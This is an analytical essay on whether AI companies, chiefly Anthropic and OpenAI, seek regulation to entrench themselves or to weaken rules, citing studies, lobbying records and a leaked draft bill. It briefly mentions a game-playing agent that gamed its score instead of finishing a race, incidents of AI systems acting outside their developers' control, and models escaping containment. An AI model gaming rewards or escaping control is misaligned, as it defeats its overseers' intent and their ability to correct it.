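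Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, writing that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in long queues for approval while China went ahead without those limits. Fortune quotes him as saying that Amodei believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks himself believes it is "too powerful to centralize".

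Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though food-safety rules are probably easier for chains than for family businesses. This is a fair answer to the claim that all regulation ends in monopoly. But only a handful of companies compete to build the most capable AI models, so losing one or two of them would matter much more than losing a hundred of a city's restaurants.

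The accusation is now a standard reply to Amodei's proposals. In December, The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who stood to benefit most from his rules. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, finds the word "capture" too mild, arguing that big business doesn't need to capture these regulations because it created them and already controls them.

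### Five premises

The free-market think tank R Street published one of the more careful versions of the argument in April 2026. Together with what other critics have added, it comes to this:

1. Complying with safety rules is largely a fixed cost. An audit or a legal department costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one. This is an empirical claim, and the answer will vary from rule to rule.
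2. The leading companies can pay that cost, and new entrants cannot. This is also empirical, and it depends on which developers a rule covers.
3. Cheap rivals and open-weight models threaten the leading companies' profit margins. Prices, margins and market shares can confirm or refute this.
4. Officials depend on the companies for expertise, so the companies can shape the rules. Anyone can observe the dependence, but it is harder to show that it changed a particular rule.
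5. Public fear of AI lowers the political price of rules that favour the companies. Polls can measure the fear. Its effect on legislators is mostly an inference.

If all five are true, the leading companies have a reason to want safety rules and a good chance of getting ones that suit them. That conclusion is about incentives, but Sacks also says that Anthropic is pursuing a strategy, and to support that he needs evidence of what Anthropic intends.

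### Who can afford to comply

The technology adviser Eric Miller writes in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that Anthropic has the staff to understand and follow complicated rules, and a ten-person startup does not. He compares this with drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drugs reach the market. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* argued in November 2025 that regulation would benefit only Anthropic and other "highly capitalized incumbents".

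Neither article estimates what an audit or a safety test would cost. A company that has nearly caught up with Anthropic is also a bigger threat to it than the ten-person startup. Such a company has probably spent a great deal on training already, so an audit would add proportionally little to its costs. Fixed costs would have to be large compared with the cost of building a competitive model to keep out serious competitors.

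Miller's argument about open-weight models applies whatever an audit costs. If the government could block models that failed a safety test, and open-weight models tended to fail because nobody can supervise them after release, their commercial users would have to move to a paid service such as Anthropic's. This is the strongest part of the accusers' case on cost, though it depends on what the test requires.

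The accusers cite evidence from banking. Andreessen points to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks then became much larger. In *The Precautionary Empire*, written for Andreessen's firm, a16z, McCune (2025) adds that more than a thousand community banks have closed since the act, and blames compliance costs that only the largest banks could afford. But the number of American banks had been falling since the mid-1980s, and he does not say how many of these community banks would have closed anyway.

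### Raising rivals' costs

It may seem odd that a company would ask for a rule that raises its own costs. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed how it could pay. The company's gain is roughly

q × (Δp − Δc)

where q is the quantity it sells, Δp is the rise in the market price, and Δc is the rise in its own cost per unit. The company profits if the price rises by more than its unit cost. The price rises because competitors with higher costs charge more or leave the market.

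Suppose that an audit costs every developer $10 million a year. A large developer sells 100 million monthly subscriptions a year, and a small one sells 1 million. The audit adds 10 cents to the large developer's cost per subscription and $10 to the small one's. If the market price then rises by 50 cents, the large developer gains 100 million × ($0.50 − $0.10), or $40 million. The small one, if it survives, loses $9.5 million. (The numbers are invented.)

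Raising rivals' costs is a much better strategy than the price war that McGee thought too expensive for Standard Oil, because a company can profit from it straight away, even if its rivals stay in business.

In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, a well-known example from the coal industry, a small mining company alleged that large mines and the miners' union had agreed on high wages for the whole industry. It said they had also persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies selling coal to a federal power authority. High wages hurt the large mines less, because machines did more of their work. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that lobbying officials for such a rule did not violate antitrust law, even if the purpose was to eliminate competition.

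The columnist Ann Coulter (2026), in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, recalls that Philip Morris lobbied hard for the 2009 law that restricted tobacco marketing. The company had about half of the American cigarette market. The law banned free samples and branded merchandise, which a new brand might have used to become known. Smokers already knew Marlboro, so the ban cost Philip Morris little and may have saved it money. This is a closer precedent for the accusation against AI companies than anything Standard Oil did. But health groups also supported the law, and it could reduce smoking even if it protected Marlboro from new brands.

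The formula also shows that the strategy fails if the developers who keep prices down are exempt from the law, or work abroad and can ignore it. The market price then barely moves, so Δp is close to zero and a company that asked for the rule pays to comply with almost no gain from higher prices. Amodei says that Anthropic tries to design its proposals to favour smaller competitors by exempting them. If the proposals work as he says, the accusers' theory implies that Anthropic would lose money on them, at least where its competition comes from exempt companies.

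Delay also costs money, and it may cost the leaders most. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Waiting for approval uses up some of that time. A developer that sells last year's capabilities cheaply has less to lose from waiting. Leading companies would therefore gain from an approval system only if it held back their competitors enough to make up for the lost sales.

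### Anthropic's finances

R Street thinks the leading companies want protection because they face so much competition. It cites research finding that five or six companies have taken turns having the best model, with another ten close behind. By its figures, the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Customers benefit from this competition, but a company that must keep spending to stay ahead might prefer the government to slow its competitors down.

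Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly". According to figures in Fortune, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when its annualised revenue was $47 billion. That price, about 20 times a year's revenue, makes sense only if they expected enormous growth or very high profits. Karpf notes that before its stock market listing, the company was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. If open-weight models became good enough for most customers, Anthropic would struggle to justify such numbers and would lose some of the income it needs to train its next model.

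Anthropic clearly has a motive to limit competition, but so far it has not needed a federal licensing law to grow. By August 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $65 billion, more than seven times the level at the end of 2025, even as its rivals cut their prices. Every AI company with a high valuation would like less competition, yet Meta rejects review before release and Anthropic asks for it. Something else must explain why they disagree, such as what they believe about the danger or how they make their money.

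Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei shared his essay calling for federal rules, Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*. The rise is weak evidence that investors expected the rules to protect the company, because share prices move for many reasons and investors had little cause to think the rules would pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. A more informative test would be whether the shares of Anthropic's competitors fell whenever such a law became more likely.

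### Expertise and fear

Few legislators understand how frontier models work, so they have to ask people who do, many of whom work for the companies. Altman explained the technology to more than 60 House members over dinner the night before his 2023 testimony. R Street warns that companies can use this position to influence a law's definitions so that the costs fall on others. It adds that large companies have already paid for their lobbyists and contacts, while people who have not yet founded a company have no one to speak for them. The small refiners in Stigler's oil example got generous quotas, but they already existed and could lobby for those quotas.

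Officials can also get advice from people outside the leading AI companies, such as Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who testified beside Altman and also wanted a federal agency. A company can profit from regulation without excluding anyone. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that IBM wanted rules because customers had to trust the technology, and that trust was the company's "license to operate". The Chicago meat packers had a similar reason to want a government stamp on their beef.

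On public fear, R Street cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high, and only 25 percent said the same of its benefits. A politician who helps a large company keep out competitors would normally expect criticism. But if voters are frightened, whether or not the danger is real, the politician can deflect that criticism by saying that the law protects them.

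Coulter says companies always use scare stories to win such favours. Her best example is the airlines, which warned for decades that more competition would make flying dangerous. Congress deregulated them in 1978, and fatal crashes became much rarer. However, deregulation removed controls on fares and routes, while the Federal Aviation Administration went on certifying aircraft and pilots. The airlines were wrong about competition, but flying became safer under strict safety regulation, so the example is a poor argument against safety rules for AI.

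Gavin Baker, an investor who shares Sacks's suspicions of Anthropic, complained in August that Amodei's warnings were turning people against AI and feeding opposition to data centres. If he is right, frightening the public harms Anthropic along with the rest of the industry, and the accusers have to explain why the company would still consider it a worthwhile strategy.

### Capture without bad faith

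Andreessen portrays the Bootleggers as villains, but the model he borrowed applies even without villains. The economist Bruce Yandle described it in 1983, using the example of laws in some American towns and counties that banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers profited from them because their legal competitors had to close that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, which the bootleggers could not have done, and the two groups did not have to meet or conspire.

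R Street allows for even more sincerity, calling many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and saying that people inside an industry may share their concerns. Such a person could still propose a rule that suits his employer. Someone who has spent years testing models for dangerous capabilities, and believes in the tests, is likely to suggest that the law require them. His company already runs the tests, so the rule costs it almost nothing, while a competitor with a different approach to safety has to set them up from scratch.

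In this version of the argument, it matters little whether Amodei means what he says. Proof of his sincerity would answer Sacks, but R Street could accept it and still object to the rules. But this version accuses no one of much wrongdoing, and R Street has to use "capture" more loosely than Moss and Carpenter, whose definition requires intent.

R Street overreaches when it says that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the rules directly. The loss of competition might be the same, but if the Baptists are right about the danger, the public also gets some protection. R Street presents its warning as valid "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks", and Andreessen says that Bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right. But anyone deciding whether to accept the rule needs to know how large the risks are. Higher chatbot prices would be a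 small cost if the rule prevented an engineered epidemic, but they would be pointless if there was never any danger.

R Street would rely instead on what it calls private ordering. Insurers, rating firms and voluntary standards bodies would compete to set rules for AI developers, and those that gave bad assurances would lose customers. This could work well when the customer is the one who gets hurt. It is less promising for harms to other people, since a business that buys an AI model has little reason to pay extra to protect them. Private regulators, like public ones, can also end up serving the industry. R Street mentions credit-rating agencies as a model, but before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and they were paid by the banks that issued them.

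### What the accusers stand to gain

Many of the accusers have their own financial interest. Andreessen's firm invests in startups that would have to follow the rules or compete with companies that could afford to follow them. McCune writes that the firm built its political operation so that new companies could compete "without getting shut out by entrenched interests". Sacks is also a venture investor.

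Some very large companies also favour fewer restrictions. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed a letter supporting open-weight models. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* discusses this as a case of "commoditizing complements", which means helping to make the things customers use with your product cheaper. People who download a free model still need chips to run it on, which Nvidia sells, or a data centre, which Microsoft rents out.

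Andreessen suggests that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to spread alarm about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". By that standard, anyone who profits from reassuring people about AI is probably one too, including Andreessen. The test is too crude to be much use against either side. Whoever makes an argument about fixed costs, its strength depends on the numbers behind it.

An accuser's interests matter more when people have to take his word for a claim. Baker, the critic who passed on Amodei's supposed remark about Anthropic becoming the only private company in the world, has not named his sources. Anthropic's chief communications officer called the story "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed it.

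## The opposite charge: that the companies work for rules that are too weak

Many academics and safety advocates also accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, but they expect it to produce too little regulation. They say a company endorses regulation in general, which is easy and popular, and then works on the details until the law requires little more than the company already does. The Chicago meat packers did much the same with federal inspection in 1906.

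A company can profit from a weak law even if the law treats all its competitors the same, because it avoids the cost of a stricter one. If no stricter law is likely, however, the company can oppose regulation altogether instead of supporting a weak law. The charge is therefore most plausible where strict rules already exist or seem likely.

### What policy experts fear

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture broadly enough to include lobbying that weakens a rule. They point out that most people in the AI debate use the word only in Stigler's sense, for strict rules that keep out newcomers. They also doubt that some corporate accusations of capture are sincere, and cite Andreessen's as an example.

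They conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks. The interviewers contacted nobody who was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked what regulation should achieve and what the industry wanted from it, then showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most.

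| Channel of influence | Rough meaning | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems officials take up | 15 |
| Advocacy | Arguing the company's case to officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing the researchers and think tanks that officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people and companies | 7 |
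| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. One feared "weak requirements baked into legally binding requirements". Others mentioned exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation, and rules that would apply to the businesses using a model but not to the developer that trained it. Most did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had.

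The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much it changed any policy. Showing people a list also prompts them to agree with what is on it. The researchers had good reason to leave out company employees, but those employees know most about what the companies ask for in private. Companies were also asking for much less at the time of the interviews, which took place more than two years before the appeals of 2026.

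A deeper problem is that a rule can be judged too weak only against a goal, and the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

The disagreement about goals affects how people judge particular clauses. Interviewees said that companies had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and by raising the level of computing power at which a model counted as advanced. Critics who fear entrenchment would welcome both changes, because they spare startups and open-weight developers. A safety advocate can see the higher threshold as a loophole while a venture investor sees it as fair treatment, and both can be right about its effect.

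### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), tried to measure the industry's methods. The researchers, most of them at Trinity College Dublin, Carnegie Mellon, Delft and Edinburgh, compiled a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories from earlier research and media reports. They read 25 articles to check that the list worked, then 75 articles from Reuters. In each one they marked every mechanism they found and any story told to justify it.

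They found 249 instances in the 100 articles. The most common categories were "Discourse & Epistemic Influence" (how people talk and think about AI) and "Elusion of law" (violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws). The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

The 249 instances are mechanisms of capture that a reader recognised in an article, not the number of times the industry captured a regulator. Two articles about one lobbying campaign could therefore add to the count twice, and Birhane and colleagues say that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs. Reporters also write about what is new or scandalous. They seldom cover a meeting at which an official listened to a lobbyist and then ignored him, and they can't cover a meeting they never hear about.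 Without a similar count for, say, drug companies, it is hard to tell whether two and a half instances per article is a lot.

The study covers Nvidia, Apple, Amazon and Meta as well as the developers that ask for safety rules. A company that openly argues that "regulation stifles innovation" is asking for fewer rules, so it isn't pretending to want them. Breaking copyright law may deserve punishment, but it isn't regulatory capture. So the count is better evidence that the industry resists regulation than that Anthropic or OpenAI asks for rules in bad faith.

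Some of the paper's individual examples are more useful for that purpose. Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped form a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". He later joined Altman in calling for limits on superintelligence. This fits the charge that companies endorse rules in public and pay to defeat them, though he may have changed his mind. Industry also took part in drafting Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the researchers say successive drafts grew weaker until the code's protections for human rights were optional.

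### OpenAI and the European AI Act

OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels is the best-known early example of the pattern. The EU's proposed AI Act put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems like GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, should not automatically count as high-risk. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. By then the European Parliament had approved a version that did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. The final Act, adopted in 2024, gave them separate duties, with heavier ones for the most capable models.

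Altman had also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

OpenAI's different positions in Washington and Brussels are embarrassing, but less damning than they look. Its argument had some merit, since the same model can draft a birthday poem or reject a job application, and only the second use needs the kind of supervision the Act was meant to require. The licences Altman proposed were meant for models more powerful than GPT-3. OpenAI said that European officials had asked for its views. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much difference OpenAI made. Still, its proposal would have moved much of the legal burden from the company that trains a model to the companies that use it, a shift that one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared.

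Companies have since done the same with state laws on chatbots. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that tech companies were trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products.

### The draft bill that Anthropic gave to Congress

Anthropic's draft federal bill is the most detailed evidence for the charge, because it shows what the company asked for when it did not expect the public to read it. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the policy framework the company had been advocating since June and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

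The bill's duties apply to frontier developers. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine these companies and their models for catastrophic risks. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. If the 72 hours start only then, an evaluator who found the risk halfway through could apparently wait until the end to report it.

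The department could not order a company to withhold a model. It would have to petition a federal court and show that the model met the bill's threshold of imminent, large-scale harm. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), this would be hard. The department would have to make its own detailed case, apart from anything an evaluator had said, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

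Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other federal agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would also preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would preempt. States could still protect children, civil rights and whistleblowers, and their courts could still hold companies liable for harm, but neither their legislatures nor their courts could suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

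Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators and preempt largely the same state laws, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, with no licensing or official standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

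The draft gave the Commerce Department no power to add standards later for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only Congress could have tightened the rules. This is an odd choice for a company that expects AI to advance very quickly. Hashim points out that Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, had recently said AI might be fully able to improve itself within about a year.

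Some parts of the draft were stronger than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim credits the draft with good rules on company security and with covering models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research. The draft also kept state liability law, the remedy that Erickson, in The Alpena News, suspected Amodei of wanting to avoid. A company that only wanted to keep its obligations low would have had little reason to include any of this.

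The standard of comparison had also changed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that when Obernolte and Trahan circulated an early version in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By October, after a summer of incidents in which AI systems had acted outside their developers' control, safety advocates were using its successor as the example of a strong bill. Anthropic's draft was weaker than that successor on the most important point, how to stop a dangerous model, but it still went much further than anything Congress had passed.

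### Anthropic's answer and Mowshowitz's objections

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within a few days. He said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's framework written as a bill. He added that his team had shared this version with a few offices, and that it did not include everything Anthropic wants in law. Some ideas, he said, such as Amodei's proposals for slowing development, were too new to put into legal language. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of catastrophe very seriously, quotes and disputes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

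Mowshowitz accepts that a company circulates a bill it hopes to pass, which may fall short of its ideal. This worries him because a first draft sets the terms for later bargaining, and Anthropic's draft suggested that the company would be content with a compromise he considers unacceptable.

Cimino said that Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He noted that federal law already takes precedence in nuclear safety, and that some members of Congress would hesitate to support any bill that did not limit regulation somewhere. But he agreed to revise the wording to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not the very strong standard that Anthropic itself had required.

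They disagreed most about blocking models. Cimino wanted a court to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as it can with urgent workplace dangers, but thought such a great power needed safeguards against abuse. He also said that an independent evaluator's assessment was meant to support the government's request. This is hard to reconcile with a draft that required the court to give the evaluator no deference.

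Mowshowitz thought the workplace comparison was poor. A regulator can weigh costs against benefits when the danger is a faulty machine, but losing control of an advanced AI system might be impossible to undo. Even under workplace safety law, he added, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. In his view it can already do this in practice, as it had with Anthropic's Fable 5, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with American allies. He preferred a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court.

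The Fable 5 episode suggests a motive that has little to do with competitors. Hashim describes Anthropic as trying to protect itself from "a capricious executive branch" that has targeted it. A developer in that position would want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department, whether or not it also worried about its costs. A civil libertarian with no financial stake in Anthropic might want the same. Mowshowitz also takes the danger of abuse seriously, but he thinks Anthropic put its business interests first when it chose how to respond.

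Cimino said that Anthropic had copied the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people from California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz regards them as an old compromise, made when the industry was in a stronger position to demand high thresholds.

On 7 December, Amodei said that he had not read the document, that his staff had gone beyond what he intended by writing a complete text, and that its language on preemption was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

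This may be true, and if so, the draft is weaker evidence of what Amodei personally wants. That matters less for judging the company, because its spokesperson had supported the contents in October, before the criticism built up. A wording mistake could explain why the preemption clause was so broad, but it explains the court procedure less convincingly, because Cimino defended that procedure in principle even as he offered to discuss the details. In any case, Anthropic promised to revise the draft because safety advocates attacked it in public, which they could do only because somebody leaked it.

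### When both charges could be true

A company that wanted to shut out its rivals would ask for demanding tests, expensive audits, a regulator with the power to block models, and a coverage threshold low enough to include the competitors it worried about. If it instead wanted to avoid strict regulation, it would ask for light duties, friendly auditors, a high bar for enforcement, and a federal law that overrides stricter state laws.

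Anthropic's draft looks much more like the second request. A company that wanted the government to block its competitors' models would be unlikely to make blocking them so difficult. In June dossier.today's *The Federal AI Moat* (2026) had attacked a proposal for mandatory outside audits as "a textbook regulatory moat". But if Bullock is right that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to be cheap and undemanding, the draft's audits would do little to keep startups out. Anthropic would then gain little from raising its rivals' costs. It would gain from escaping stricter laws, but so would every other developer those laws cover.

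Support for preemption also suggests that a company is not trying to entrench itself. The savings from a single federal rulebook matter most to companies with few lawyers, which is one reason startup investors often want preemption too.

Both charges could still be true of the same law if it were expensive for small developers to obey but did little for safety. For example, a law might require hundreds of pages of documentation for every new model but almost never let anyone stop a dangerous one. To show that both charges hold, a critic would need to estimate what compliance costs a small developer and argue that the law's tests are weak.

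A law could also be weak for the leading companies and strict for everyone else, for instance if it required only the tests that the leaders already run. Similarly, a chatbot law that exempted Google's main products but covered a startup's would be lenient toward Google and put the startup at a disadvantage.

Finally, both charges could be true of one company if it favoured licences for new models, which would limit entry, and resisted liability for the harm its own models cause. OpenAI's requests in Washington and Brussels are not a clear example, because they concerned models of very different power, and by 2025 Altman had turned against requiring approval in advance. Critics who make both charges need to say which clause they think would exclude rivals and which would lighten the company's own obligations. Otherwise they can treat any strict proposal as an attempt to exclude rivals and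 any mild one as an attempt to avoid regulation, and no proposal a company could make would count in its favour.

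## The case that the advocacy is sincere

David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025 in response to a speech by Jack Clark, the co-founder who led its policy work. The speech was a strange one for a lobbyist. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, people turn on the light and find real creatures, while others spend enormous sums to convince them that they are looking at clothes. He recalls phoning Amodei late at night to say, "I am worried that you continue to be right".

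Clark made few policy requests. He wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and the public to force the companies to publish what they know about job losses, users' mental health and misbehaving models. He didn't mention licences or government approval. He did tell a conference audience, and later his newsletter's subscribers, that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". A suspicious reader could see a secret strategy in this remark, but someone with a secret strategy would be unlikely to publicise it.

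In *AI #138 Part 2*, Mowshowitz collected reactions from people who thought Clark was sincere. One, who worked at OpenAI, a competitor, called the sincerity obvious. Another, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that nobody would publish something that sounded so bizarre to ordinary people without believing it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) wrote that the idea of AI safety as a commercial tactic is a "convenient line" for those who want AI to develop faster.

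### What Anthropic replied

Clark replied politely to Sacks that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation, and that simple federal rules would help startups if small companies were exempt. In remarks that The Decoder quotes, he asked why AI should not carry labels when food, medicine and aircraft do. He also thought that modest rules now would make the government less likely to overreact later, as he believed it had with nuclear power. Avoiding an overreaction is a commercial motive, and he stated it openly. It fits the charge that companies want mild rules to avoid strict ones better than the charge that they want to shut out rivals.

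A few days later, Amodei (2025) said in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that tens of thousands of startups used Anthropic's products and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". He added that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies in California's SB 53. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to hurt startups in general. But most of these startups build on Anthropic's models and don't train competing ones, so Anthropic could want them as customers and still prefer to have few competitors.

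Amodei went further in a long post on X in August 2026, rejecting the idea that people must choose between giving AI to a few companies through regulation and distributing it widely. He argued that fair institutions can also spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. He also said that Anthropic wanted more rigorous tests for the most advanced models than for those catching up, which "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers". He supported Hassabis's idea of a body like FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. If Amodei is right about who would lose from his proposals, people can confirm it by checking the proposals, without having to trust his motives.

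He also denied that warnings from AI executives had caused the public's dislike of AI, which he blamed on a long-standing distrust of companies and governments. He said the fairest criticism of Anthropic was that it had not yet delivered the benefits it promised. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that Amodei and Altman had recently softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. If so, commercial pressure may be weakening their warnings, whereas Sacks describes it as strengthening them. An executive who thought fear was good for business would have had good reason to keep frightening people before a share sale.

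### Fears that came before the products

Some people who now run AI companies were worried about AI long before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered disease. TIME reports that when he used to raise the subject, many people found it "completely bonkers".

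Altman called for regulation in early 2015, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator and OpenAI did not exist. The first part of his blog post described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. *Machine intelligence, part 2* proposed a new government agency to which companies would periodically show what their systems could do. He suggested that, past a certain point, the law might confine development to computers with no network connection, require a person to approve each round of self-improvement, and make companies submit some of their code to outside reviewers. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported the post that March, more than eight years before his Senate testimony.

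Altman thanked Dario Amodei in particular for reading drafts. In 2016 Amodei was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes ways a machine learning system can do harm that its designers never intended. That December he and Clark, both then at OpenAI, published an example from a boat-racing video game. They had trained a program to get a high score, and it learned to keep circling through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, without ever finishing the race.

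In July 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with about 55 staff, Amodei told a careers podcast that a powerful enough AI could destroy humanity if its developers handled safety badly (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). He did not think this was the likely outcome, and he disagreed with people who did. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke usually comes from a barbecue. His moderate tone makes it hard to read the interview as an attempt to scare anyone.

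There was little money to be made from worrying about AI risk at the time. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of two of the main research groups in the field at about $1 million each.

These texts are strong evidence against the idea that the companies invented the danger to protect their sales, but weaker evidence about which laws the companies want today, and why. Altman asked for regulation in 2015, but in 2017 Amodei talked about research, not rules, and said he was not trying to slow AI down, though he now is. The technology has advanced enormously since then, which could explain the change, but his company has also become far more valuable.

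Altman's early statements also show a mix of belief and ambition. His post said that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and within months he was planning a laboratory of his own. In June 2015 he told an audience that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies" (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*). Later that month he wrote to Elon Musk about a letter calling for regulation, which he wanted to release once the laboratory was under way (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). The email suggests he was sincere, since he was making the same case in private as in public, but it also shows him timing the letter to suit his new organisation.

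Greg Brockman's private notes fit this case less well. In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were arguing over who would control it, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) calls the notes the most damaging evidence in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury nevertheless sided with Altman. A person can want a billion dollars and also fear that AI will go wrong, but his opinion about which rules are reasonable may need checking.

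People at Anthropic describe similar pressures. When the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Amodei said the same month that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports both remarks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described making money as something for "down the road" when it introduced an early interview with Amodei and his sister Daniela. Anthropic's revenue is now tens of billions of dollars a year.

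Financial interests can also affect which believers end up in charge. Someone who thought AI was too dangerous to build would not found an AI company, and someone who thought it would never amount to much could not raise billions of dollars for one. The people who remain believe that AI is dangerous and that they should build it anyway, so they will naturally favour rules that let a careful company carry on. This can happen without anyone lying, and checking what they wrote in 2015 won't detect it.

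### Support from outside the companies

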